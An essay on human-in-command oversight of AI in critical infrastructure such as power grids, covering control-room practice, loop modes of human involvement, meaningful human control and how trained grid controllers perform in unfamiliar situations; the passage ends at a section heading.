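# Human-in-command control of AI in critical infrastructure when events are unexpected and choices are ethical

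## Critical infrastructure, its control rooms and the AI used in them

Under human-in-command oversight, people set the goals, limits and escalation rules for an AI system and decide whether, when and how to use it. Researchers propose it for crises in critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power grids, waterworks, railways and hospitals whose failure would disrupt vital functions of society. These crises can bring events that nobody planned for and choices in which every option harms someone. Whether this oversight could work in a crisis depends partly on how these systems normally run, who or what already makes the decisions in them, and how much of that work AI now does.

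### What counts as critical infrastructure

The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, network or system, or part of one, that an organisation needs to provide an essential service. A service is essential if vital societal functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment depend on it. The directive covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and the production, processing and distribution of food. An annex lists the kinds of organisation in each sector. Energy includes the operators of transmission grids, which carry high-voltage electricity over long distances. Transport includes rail infrastructure managers and air traffic control providers.

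Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the critical entities on their territory. The main test is whether an incident would significantly disrupt an essential service, so not every company in these sectors qualifies. Governments consider the number of users, the area affected, the likely length of the disruption, the available alternatives and how much other sectors rely on the service. Seven member states face court proceedings over the directive, according to Water News Europe's *Seven EU countries taken to Court for failing to protect critical entities*.

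Electricity receives so much attention because other sectors depend on it. Hospitals, water pumps and railway signals all need power. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes electricity and information technology as hubs through which a local failure often escalates.

Many of these sectors also run physical equipment, such as valves, breakers and signals. The hardware and software that monitors and moves this equipment is called operational technology. An error in it can injure people, whereas one in an office program may lose money or data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies at home and abroad, gives examples that include dams, wastewater treatment and the automated flow of road traffic. Sharma and Pursiainen note that banking,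 finance and public administration make little use of machines that act on the physical world, and that their problems lie mainly in cybersecurity.

### A control room and an overloaded line

A small group of operators in a control room monitors and steers a network that may cover a whole country. Grid operators mainly watch voltage, power flows and frequency. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which sets European rules for running transmission grids, a grid is in its normal state only if voltage and power flows are within security limits and frequency stays close to the European standard of 50 hertz.

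Suppose that on a windy afternoon an alarm warns that a power line between a coast with many wind farms and a large city is carrying too much current. The current heats the conductor and makes the metal expand. If nobody intervenes, automatic equipment will eventually disconnect the line. Its power will then shift to neighbouring lines, which may also overload.

*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes how operators handle such a case. It draws on an industry workshop that included the companies that run the French and Dutch grids. The operator first checks the measured flows and the positions of the breakers, which show how heavily each line is loaded and how much margin remains. Forecasts of generation and demand, maintenance schedules and weather risks show how the load may develop. The operator must also check whether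 the grid would stay within its limits if it lost any one of the N elements in service, which engineers call the N−1 condition. A line can therefore need relief even when its present load is acceptable.

The operator can open or close breakers to reroute power, or redispatch generation, which means ordering one power station to produce less and another to produce more. Batteries can absorb or release energy. The operator can also limit consumption, most drastically by load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Some of these remedies may be temporarily unavailable because certain switches need a pause between operations. Each remedy also has a last time to decide, the latest moment it can start and still take effect before the deadline.

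Grid engineers use experience to choose which remedies to test in simulation, because they can't simply look up the answer in a manual. They also weigh the probability of a failure against its consequences, since an early precaution costs money even if the failure never happens.

The operator seldom resolves an overload alone. A difficult one may require coordination with field crews, other control centres, market participants such as power producers, or the operators of neighbouring grids. To avoid disputes during an event, operating rules name a lead operator in advance, either by geographic responsibility or by escalation to management, so on an ordinary day everyone knows who decides.

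### Layers of control by speed

Operators are one of several layers of control, and some layers act faster. The times below are order-of-magnitude figures and vary by sector.

| Layer | Reaction time | Who or what acts | Example from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Devices with preset triggers | A relay trips the breakers after a short circuit |
| Automatic regulation | Seconds | Controllers in power stations and batteries | Output rises when the frequency falls |
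| Operation | Minutes | Control-room staff | An operator redispatches generation to relieve a line |
| Direction | Hours | Managers, regulators and governments | A ministry asks the public to save electricity |

Railways and air traffic control have the same slower layers. Mussi and colleagues report that rail controllers often have minutes to reschedule trains after an accident or a technical failure. Air traffic supervisors make some decisions within minutes and prepare others one to two hours ahead, for example when they know the military will close part of the airspace.

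No person can take part in a decision that lasts milliseconds. By the time an operator reads the first alarm, protection and regulation have already acted, and the operator has to start from the resulting state. Engineers influence these layers beforehand, when they choose the settings.

Much of the fast equipment is also conventional automation. Engineers wrote its rules in advance, and it applies them the same way each time. CISA distinguishes this fixed logic from machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. The difference matters when interpreting past blackouts and accidents, because we can infer little about how a trained model would have behaved from a relay that disconnected a line at its preset limit.

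### Out of the loop, on the loop, in the loop

Three terms describe a person's role in relation to an AI system that can act. Sharma and Pursiainen give an example infrastructure task for each.

Human-out-of-the-loop means that the AI acts within built-in limits without routine human involvement. One example is balancing load in a smart grid within milliseconds, which people are physically too slow to do. This approach requires designers to have built in safeguards and a fallback, meaning a tested way to keep the service running without the AI.

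In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. This suits steady operation generally and predictive maintenance, in which software estimates from sensor data when a pump or transformer will need repair. The person is there in case the AI misreads a physical anomaly.

Under human-in-the-loop control, a person must approve an action before the AI can carry it out. Sharma and Pursiainen assign this type of control to restoring service after an outage and reconfiguring a network, where a mistake could do serious physical or social harm.

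If nobody responds, an AI with a person on the loop goes ahead, while an AI with a person in the loop waits. Either can be wrong. On the overloaded line, waiting lets the conductor keep heating, but going ahead on a faulty measurement could disconnect the wrong equipment.

Sharma and Pursiainen present these modes as ideal types, and their proposed pairing of modes with tasks is based on reasoning rather than an experiment. They also expect one organisation to use several modes at once. The terms fit less well where software only gives advice, because the person who reads its output must also carry out the decision.

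### AI in control rooms in late 2026

The clearest case of deployed AI that takes actions itself comes from Switzerland. When electricity supply and demand differ, the national grid operator activates a reserve called control energy to balance them. According to Swissgrid (2026), an AI tool called the Optimizer Autopilot now predicts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators regularly check the results.

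The tool grew out of several master's theses and at first only gave advice. Control-room staff who had activated control energy for decades doubted that a machine could do it better. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took too much of their time, and the company brought in interns to help raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, a joint team put the automatic version into live operation.

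This looks like human-on-the-loop control, although Swissgrid describes checks on results and does not explain how an operator would interrupt the tool. The account also comes from the company itself. The task suits AI because it recurs throughout the day and its aim is easy to state, so good performance on it is weak evidence of how such a tool would behave in a blackout.

The AI deployed to help manage congestion, or overloaded lines, only advises operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, uses it to find remedies for congestion expected within the next 24 hours. Its designers made it present evidence for and against a range of options, because a single recommendation,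 which the operator can only accept or reject, encourages people to rely on the machine too much or too little. According to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, the first tools of this kind, including GridOptions, still assist operators by supplying context and recommendations. TenneT has also sped up its simulations without changing who makes the decisions. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new in-house analysis platform runs standard security calculations at least ten times faster.

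*Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 benchmark by the British system operator NESO, covers software that searches for better ways to connect a grid's lines and substations. Operators already do this by hand, but normally with one prepared switching action at a time and only rarely two. NESO and its consultants interviewed six vendors and nine grid operators and did desk research. They found such tools in live use at 13 transmission operators. One in North America is credited with saving $100 million in congestion costs.

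Most of the tools, however, use conventional mathematics, and only a handful of operators had begun to apply machine learning. NESO also judged that the tools were still confined to test environments or limited control-room support. A support team typically runs the simulations and advises the operators, because the software is not integrated with the systems that monitor and switch the grid. No tool yet handled thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale.

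CISA sorts AI uses by their level in an industrial network. It finds predictive models mainly in the operational levels, from sensors up to site-wide supervision, and language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly in business systems, further from the equipment. Its list includes both established and potential uses, so it is not evidence of how common any of them is. The list also includes small pre-trained models that run inside some modern controllers, for tasks such as balancing load or keeping equipment in a known safe state. AI can therefore also act in the fast layers, in places that no operator watches on a screen.

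*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes language-model agents connected to grid simulation software at the French grid operator RTE. These agents are programs that break a request into steps and call other software to carry them out. In preliminary tests, some on models of RTE's real grid, an agent completed a multi-step N−1 study. This is research on simulated networks, and the design requires experts to validate the work. The paper lists reliability over long tasks among the problems that remain before operational use. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time, but the funding is little evidence that operators are using such tools.

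Evidence on railways and air traffic control is about a year older. The Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System monitors traffic in real time and offers dynamic routing options. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, traffic management systems rely heavily on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Machine learning was entering the field through projects such as German Railway's automatic dispatching assistant and experiments in Flatland, a simulator where software agents learn to reroute trains by trial and error. Mussi and colleagues describe two designs that railways were exploring. In one, the AI reschedules trains and carries out the new plan while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. In the other, the dispatcher and the AI work out the plan together.

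Air traffic control has changed least. Human controllers and planners are ultimately responsible for safety. Their supervisors split and merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that divide up the traffic. Mussi and colleagues found that supervisors had no integrated decision-support tool for this task. They propose an AI system that would predict when a sector needs splitting and then either recommend a plan or implement it. In one intermediate setting, "management by consent", the system would act only with human approval, which is human-in-the-loop control.

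In these examples, AI acts only in routine work, and the AI that helps with congestion leaves the action to people. Both fit into layers that have their own ways of coping. Relays have settings, operators have procedures and simulations, and ministries have emergency plans. These, like a model's training data, reflect what people expected or what has happened before. A failure may match none of them, and each remaining option may leave a different group of people without power, water or transport. Who decides when none of the usual layers provides an adequate response?

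## What human-in-command means

Supporters of human-in-command oversight say that people should decide, but have differed over what people should decide and when. A parliament that bans a kind of AI could be in command, and so could a crisis director who sets new limits on a system already running.

### Three definitions

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society groups. On 31 May 2017 it adopted *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion on the social effects of AI. In the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* press release, the opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for people to retain control over machines at all times. She meant that people should have technical control and also decide "if, when and how AI is used", including what tasks they transfer to it and whether they accept AI that may jeopardise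 their safety.

This first definition is about society's choices. The EESC's *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), another opinion with Muller as rapporteur, is blunter. It urges the European Commission always to keep open the option of not accepting a given type or use of AI at all, and calls this the human-in-command approach. For example, a parliament, a regulator or a company's board might decide whether AI may operate a power grid's breakers, normally long before any emergency.

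Human-in-command has been open to different interpretations from the start. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller also thought that a machine could make a decision only if a person could explain the reasons for it, and that people should make high-risk decisions themselves. The EESC's *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, its opinion on the proposed EU AI Act, cited human-in-command as grounds for reserving certain decisions for humans by law. The EESC's Employers' Group later endorsed the same principle but argued that existing law was enough.

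In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission applied the idea to individual AI systems. The group's non-binding guidelines define human-in-command as people's ability to oversee an AI system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, the economy, law and ethics, and to choose when and how to use it in any particular situation. People may decide not to use the system, set the level of human discretion during its use, or ensure they can override its decisions. The Commission reproduced this definition in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

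The words "any particular situation" extend the decision about whether to use AI to day-to-day operations. A grid company could approve an AI tool for ordinary days and still switch it off tonight. Oversight of the overall activity also covers patterns that nobody would notice in single decisions. If an AI system chooses which districts lose power in a shortage, an operator who checks one cut at a time might find each defensible and miss that the system has cut off the same district ten times over a winter.

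Neither definition specifies what instructions people should give an AI system in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen partly fill this gap by describing the person in command as a policy-maker who defines the system's goals, safety limits, rules of engagement and escalation thresholds. The AI operates only within these constraints. In a power grid, the goal might be to keep as many homes supplied as possible, and a safety limit might be the highest current that a line can carry. A rule of engagement could allow the AI to redispatch generation but forbid it to disconnect customers. An escalation threshold is a condition fixed in advance, such as a shortage of a certain size, at which a decision passes to a person or to a more senior person.

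Sharma and Pursiainen also specify that command applies in crises and disaster recovery. Their definition leaves out the decision not to use AI at all, which was central for the EESC. The older definitions are still needed to cover that decision, because a person who can only adjust a system's limits has less command than one who can also withdraw the system.

### The four modes and the choice between them

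Sharma and Pursiainen list human-in-command alongside the out-of-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-the-loop modes. Those three modes differ in what a person does about a single action by the AI. Human-in-command is about the terms on which the AI acts, so it can be combined with any of them. For example, a crisis director might let an AI system reroute power under supervision but require an operator's approval before it disconnects anyone. The expert group's phrase about setting levels of human discretion fits this reading well.

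The choice of mode depends on the complexity of the task, the level of risk, the consequences of an error, legal and ethical requirements, the time available, the mental load on staff, and the respective strengths of people and AI. These criteria can conflict, and Sharma and Pursiainen don't rank or weight them. In stopping a cascade of electrical failures, for example, the severe consequences of an error favour human approval, but a person is too slow to give it. They choose automation here, provided designers have assured its safety beforehand. In general, they accept greater autonomy only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time, and if people keep authority over high-consequence and strategic decisions.

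The proposal then assigns modes to sectors for embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a drone or a robot.

| Sector | Examples of embodied AI | Usual mode | Mode when more is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Drones and robots that inspect pylons, pipelines and wind farms | On the loop or in the loop | In command during large outages or an escalating crisis |
| Transport | Autonomous vehicles and ships | On the loop | In the loop or in command during emergencies and for high-consequence decisions |
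| Water, waste water and digital infrastructure | Robots that inspect pipes, dams and undersea cables | On the loop | In the loop if an intervention affects safety or continuity of service |
| Health | Delivery robots and robot-assisted surgery | In the loop | In command for strategic and ethically sensitive decisions |
| Food | Robots that plant, spray and harvest | On the loop | In the loop if a failure may affect safety, the environment or supply |
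| Space and other harsh environments | Orbital, planetary and subsea robots | Out of the loop or on the loop | In command for strategic choices about the mission |

This scheme never assigns human-in-command to the water sector. That is odd, because a city short of drinking water may face choices as hard as one short of electricity. Robots that inspect water pipes seldom decide who gets water, but this doesn't explain the difference, since the energy robots are inspection machines too. Sharma and Pursiainen give no reason for it. Their general rule assigns human-in-command to unexpected events in critical infrastructure without excluding any sector, so the gap looks more like an omission than a judgement about water. The table is also a weak guide to control-room software, which has no physical body and may affect far more people than an inspection drone.

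Sharma and Pursiainen based this proposal on legislation, technical standards and crisis research, not on experiments. Their work therefore does not show whether an organisation that adopts human-in-command would handle a blackout better than one that relies on another mode.

### One power failure in four modes

To see how the modes would work together, suppose that the overloaded line between the windy coast and the city disconnects before anyone reduces its load. The AI in this example does more than the control-room tools that grid operators use today.

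The line's power shifts to two neighbouring lines. Within milliseconds, an AI controller at a battery near the city releases stored energy to relieve them. Nobody approves this or could stop it in time, so the person is out of the loop. The human role came months earlier, when engineers capped the battery's output and installed a conventional controller as a fallback.

The battery will soon be empty, so another AI system begins to redispatch generation. It orders power stations near the city to produce more and wind farms on the coast to produce less. An operator is on the loop, which means she watches the orders go out and can interrupt them. After a few minutes she sees that the system is using a measurement from a substation where a field crew reported a faulty sensor that morning. She stops it and continues the redispatch by hand.

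By then one of the neighbouring lines has overloaded and disconnected as well, and half the city is dark. The AI calculates an order in which to close the breakers to restore supply, but it can't close any until the operator approves, so she is now in the loop. She approves four steps and refuses the fifth, because a repair crew is working on that part of the network.

Towards evening the company realises that it cannot supply the whole city before morning. Some customers will have to go without power, and the operator has no authority to choose which ones. The company's crisis director takes command after speaking to the city government. The director allows the AI to rotate load shedding among the districts, with the goal of keeping as many homes supplied as possible. Hospitals and water pumping stations must stay connected, and no district may lose power for more than two hours at a time.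 If the shortage exceeds a tenth of demand, the director takes back the decision. The AI picks the districts and switches them off and on while the operator watches. The director could also have told the operators to shed load by hand, without the AI.

At nine o'clock, mobile phone masts in several districts stop working because their batteries can't recharge fully between power cuts. People there can no longer call an ambulance. None of the director's limits mentions phone masts. The AI is still obeying every limit, and the shortage has not reached the escalation threshold.

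### Command in advance and command during the event

The phone mast example shows a tension in the proposal. Sharma and Pursiainen define command as setting goals and limits, which people would ordinarily do beforehand, but they propose it for events that nobody foresaw. It is unclear how limits can govern a situation that the people who set them did not have in mind.

The meaning of human-in-command depends on when people exercise command. Under command in advance, people may write the goals, limits and thresholds before the event and leave the AI to keep to them. Under command during the event, they also judge the situation as it develops and can revise those terms or withdraw the AI. In the example, the director set the limits that evening and would have to change them again to protect the phone masts.

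Commands given in advance can still apply to unexpected events, because a limit needn't mention the cause of a crisis. "No hospital may lose power for longer than its own generators can run" applies equally to a storm, a cyberattack and something nobody has imagined. A company can also tie an escalation threshold to signs that the AI can't handle the situation. For instance, the decision could pass to a person if measured power flows differ from the system's forecasts by more than a set margin, even if nobody knows why.

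But limits set in advance protect only what people thought to protect, and the AI can detect problems only in what it measures. A grid system that receives no data from the phone network can't raise an alarm when that network fails. Limits can also conflict. If the grid can't stay stable with every hospital connected, people must decide which limit to relax.

Sharma and Pursiainen never separate the two kinds of command, and their wording partly supports both. Escalation thresholds only make sense if people set them in advance, and the title of policy-maker suggests someone who writes general rules and leaves others to apply them. However, Sharma and Pursiainen describe the limits in command mode as "externally set", which rules out an AI that sets its own limits but doesn't settle when people set them. They use "predefined" only for the limits of fully automated systems.

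Their account of when to use human-in-command suggests that people exercise command during the event, not only by writing rules beforehand. They reserve it for situations in which routine data and procedures are insufficient, and they want it during large failures that demand political, legal and ethical accountability. They expect infrastructure systems to switch between modes. They also value people's ability to improvise in a crisis by drawing on past experience, imagining other courses of action and making moral judgements, which someone who had only written rules in advance could not do. The expert group's definition supports this reading, since it covers the use of a system in any particular situation and the ability to override it.

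So the text supports command during the event better than command in advance alone. However, it doesn't specify how people would revise a limit, who may do so, how quickly the new limit takes effect, or what the AI should do in the meantime. In the example, the system might keep shedding load under the old rules for the twenty minutes the director needs to consult the phone company.

Letting people revise the limits also carries a risk. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and information overload impair people's judgement in a crisis, and that attention becomes more selective. A director who can protect the phone masts at nine o'clock can also drop the protection for hospitals when exhausted at midnight. Unchangeable limits are dangerous when they are wrong, but limits offer little protection against a tired person's mistakes if that person can change them alone.

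### Meaningful human control

Human-in-command resembles "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Many governments and scholars agreed that people should keep such control over these weapons, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one, intended also for civilian technology such as self-driving cars.

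Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug may fail the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing may fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They derive two conditions, tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

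Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test is what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

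The same could happen with load shedding. A system tracks whether a circuit supplies a hospital if it would recognise a hospital when the circuit supplies one, and would not report one when it doesn't. It must also act on this information as the people in charge intend, by keeping hospitals connected. A system that had only learned from old records which circuits operators usually spare could work well for years, but it would cut off an emergency hospital that opened last week in a sports hall. Tracking need not be perfect, and people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

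Tracking differs from the usual engineering notion of control. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, classic control theories emphasise the causal connection between a controller and a system, whereas tracking concerns how well the system's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. An operator can therefore have a working stop button even if the system's behaviour does not reflect her reasons.

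Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving.

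Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. A grid company would have the same problem if its software team knew that the load-shedding tool received no data about phone masts, but the crisis director did not know this.

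Human-in-command is an arrangement that gives certain decisions to certain people, and meaningful human control is a standard that such an arrangement may or may not meet. The crisis director was in command when the phones failed, but people's need to call for help was a strong moral reason to which the load-shedding software was not responding. If the director hears about the masts and changes the limits, the organisation responds to that reason even though the software alone did not. The organisation's response counts because a "system" in the theory of meaningful human control includes the people and institutions around the technology, as Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Command during the event is one way for that larger system to respond to reasons that nobody wrote into the software's limits.

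Meaningful control doesn't require anyone to be in command at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a controller may be far away and may have acted much earlier. A system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators rather than its operator's. Neither meaningful control nor being in command guarantees good aims. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack and the weapon behaves as intended, the attack is still under meaningful human control. Likewise, a crisis director with indefensible priorities would still be in command.

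The weapons debate includes a dispute about when a human must decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report one scholar's view that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can preserve human control, even if nobody takes part in the attack. Others insist that a person make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can operate at a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before deploying such a weapon, a commander would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, its exposure to tampering and the chances of switching it off in time. A commander can have an official duty to make these judgments without being able to make them. The same objection applies to command in advance, since a director who signs a list of limits may not understand how the AI will apply them.

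A near-time decision is still narrower than command during the event because it covers only one attack, much as an operator in the loop approves only one switching step. In contrast, the director who protects the phone masts changes the terms for every later action.

Kozlovski raises a further difficulty, which he calls reasons underdetermination. The relevant reasons, once weighed against each other, may not favour any single course of action. Suppose that one of two districts must be disconnected on a freezing night. One has many residents who depend on medical equipment at home, and the other has many elderly people with electric heating. A system could recognise all these reasons and still have no basis for choosing between the districts. Kozlovski argues that the problem affects both tracking and tracing, and that the theory's supporters have hardly discussed it. Human-in-command settles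 who makes such a choice, but that person has no better reasons than the system had.

### Military command

"Command" and "rules of engagement" are terms from the armed forces, where rules of engagement are orders about when and how troops may use force. The military comparison is useful but limited. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, examined a 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons that required designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

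American officials avoided the word "control", which might have implied constant human input. They argued that an operator who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. Much of the directive therefore dealt with design, testing and training. Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, because it rests on how far people can trust the system's performance. Direct control concerns how much the system depends on a person while it operates, for example whether an operator can override it. The directive also included some direct control, since a weapon that could not complete an attack as its operator intended was supposed to seek further input or break off.

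Infrastructure differs from the military in who gives and receives orders. A military commander has legal authority over subordinates, who can interpret an order and, unlike an AI system, be held accountable for disobeying it. The crisis director of a grid company can instruct the company's staff but has no authority over the hospital, the phone company or the grid operator across the border. Some of what the director needs will come from agreements or from the government.

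The instruction to break off also works less well in a power grid. A weapon that breaks off an attack may lose a military advantage, but it does no further damage itself. If a load-shedding system stops during a shortage, demand still exceeds supply, and protective equipment may disconnect customers regardless of who they are. Whoever commands an AI system in critical infrastructure must therefore also decide what keeps the service running after the AI stops.

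## Situations where data and procedures run out

Sharma and Pursiainen want people in command when routine data and procedures are not enough. The case for this depends on how often such situations arise and whether people handle them better than AI does.

### What makes a situation unexpected

A situation is unexpected if the AI's training data and the organisation's procedures don't cover it well enough to settle what to do. This depends on how well prepared the organisation and its AI are, not on how likely the situation is, so the same flood can be routine for one water company and unexpected for another.

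A rare event may not be unexpected if someone foresaw it. A grid company might lose a whole substation once in thirty years, but if its engineers have simulated the loss and written a plan, the operators know what to do. Foreseeing an event doesn't help operators if nobody prepares for it. In 2008 TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. When a wave of roughly that size came in 2011, the company had not raised the plant's defences or written procedures for it.

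A new combination of known faults is harder to prepare for, because there are far more combinations than single faults. A grid with 1,000 lines and transformers has 1,000 possible single failures, which a computer can check one by one, but it has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible sets of three. Engineers may fully understand each fault and still have no plan for a case where the remedy for one makes another worse.

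Other events are missing from every model the organisation uses. The AI has no input that represents them, and no procedure mentions them. The failure of the phone masts during the rotating power cuts was a small example.

Sharma and Pursiainen similarly distinguish risks that people know about but don't fully understand, risks that people can't imagine, and "unknown knowns", where the facts are available but nobody recognises them as a risk. TEPCO's tsunami calculation arguably belongs to this last group. Sharma and Pursiainen add that some crises can be understood only afterwards, and some not even then.

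"Unexpected" also differs from "strategic", although Sharma and Pursiainen assign both kinds of situation to human-in-command. A decision is strategic if it affects many people or binds them for a long time. Closing a power station in ten years' time is strategic, but it can be fully expected. If a pump behaves in a way no engineer has seen before, switching it off may affect only one street for an afternoon. People might reserve strategic decisions for themselves because they have the right to make them, even if an AI system would make them well, whereas the usual argument for putting people in command of unexpected situations is that they will do better than the AI.

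### What people do when no rule applies

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described three levels at which people control a technical system. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and needs little conscious attention, as when an experienced operator moves between familiar screens. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule or written procedure. For example, an operator sees a familiar overload and opens the breaker that relieved it last time.

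Knowledge-based behaviour begins when a person does not recognise the situation as one they have a rule for. They must work out what they are trying to achieve, use a mental model of the system to predict what an action would do, and test the plan by thinking it through or trying it. A grid operator, for example, might have to ask whether the aim is still to supply everyone or now only to prevent a total collapse.

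This work is slow and demands concentration, and its quality depends on the person's mental model of the system. Someone whose model is wrong can reason carefully and still choose a harmful action. People may also fail to notice that a situation is new, because it can resemble a familiar one closely enough that they apply the old rule.

### The argument for human command

With these terms, the case for human command in unexpected situations has four premises and a conclusion:

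1. Situations occur in critical infrastructure that neither training data nor procedures cover.
2. AI systems perform badly in these situations.
3. People perform better in them.
4. People can act in time.
5. Therefore people should command in these situations.

The argument depends on comparing people with AI, because if both perform badly, the weakness of AI is no reason to prefer people. The conclusion also holds only if the better performer should be in charge, and it leaves open whether people might do better still with AI advice. How well people judge is a separate matter from whether they can act in time, which depends on the deadline and on how the AI hands over control.

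Such situations almost certainly occur. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that surprise is built into connected infrastructure and that better technology won't remove it. The number of possible fault combinations supports their argument, and the grid keeps changing as operators connect wind farms, batteries and data centres. But organisations can make surprises less frequent. Others had anticipated many of the events that surprised control rooms, as TEPCO's calculation shows, so some of the money spent on crisis command might be better spent on preparation.

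### How a trained controller fails

A trained controller is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, software changes these numbers until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score in a simulator. The outputs are usually sensible for inputs close to those used in training. For very different inputs, training has not determined what the output should be, but the function still produces one, often with no sign that anything is wrong. For example, a controller trained only on working power lines may have learned that a low current means spare capacity. If a line breaks and its current reads zero, the controller could try to send more power through it.

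Errors can also build up, because one poor action may move the grid into a state that the training examples never reached, which makes the next action less reliable too. Sharma and Pursiainen write that in new conditions, systems may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically.

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, tested how models handle unfamiliar grid layouts, using a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The models learned to copy two expert programs, which relieve overloads by searching through simulations for the best switching action. The training examples came from the complete grid and from six versions with one line missing. The test used two other versions, each missing a line that had not been removed in training.

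The table compares a standard neural network with a graph network, which has the grid's connections built into its structure. "Agreement" is how often a model's action matched the expert program's. "Days completed" is the share of simulated days on which the grid kept supplying its customers despite random line outages.

| Controller | Agreement, familiar grids | Agreement, new outages | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, new outages |
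|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Best graph network | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Graph network trained on the new outages | – | 80.7% | – | 92.7% |
| No action at all | – | – | 46.6% | 54.2% |

The standard network's agreement with the expert fell by more than half, but it completed almost as many days as before. De Jong and colleagues suggest that several actions are often good enough, and that many of the errors fall on a few difficult days. The new outages were also easier to handle, since even doing nothing worked on more days. The graph network trained on those outages is therefore a better baseline. Its completion rate was about five percentage points higher than that of the best network not trained on them, and nine points higher than the standard network's.

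The standard network did better when the controller simulated each action first and did nothing if the action would overload a line, completing 87.9% of days with new outages. When the expert program also took over after an overload, the figure rose to between 93% and 96%, depending on the model and the program. However, a simulation can only catch problems that it represents. These outages were also new only to the models, since the loss of one line is the standard case that grid engineers plan for.

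A larger change is a move to an unfamiliar grid. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a grid with 500 connection points after training them on grids with 30, 57 and 118. The models estimate voltages and power flows faster than conventional software, but they don't control the grid. The test measured how far their estimates violated the balance of power at each connection point. Training on all three small grids was roughly as good as training on the best single one, but still worse than training on the large grid. Randomly removing lines and generators during training gave inconsistent results. Varying the electrical properties of the lines worked better, cutting one model's error by 54.6%. The right kind of variety in the training data therefore helps, but it is difficult to choose for an event that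 nobody has imagined.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), however, describes a controller that worked on a large transmission grid it had not been trained on. A separate layer enforces safety while the controller runs, so the controller doesn't have to learn safe behaviour from examples. This design is promising for unfamiliar grids, but an event outside every model is a harder test, because someone must have specified what the safety layer checks.

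The premise that AI performs badly in unexpected situations is too strong as a general statement about trained controllers. Their performance drops in situations outside their training data, but the size of the drop depends on the controller's design, the checks around it and how new the situation is.

### Grids in which only some operators have AI

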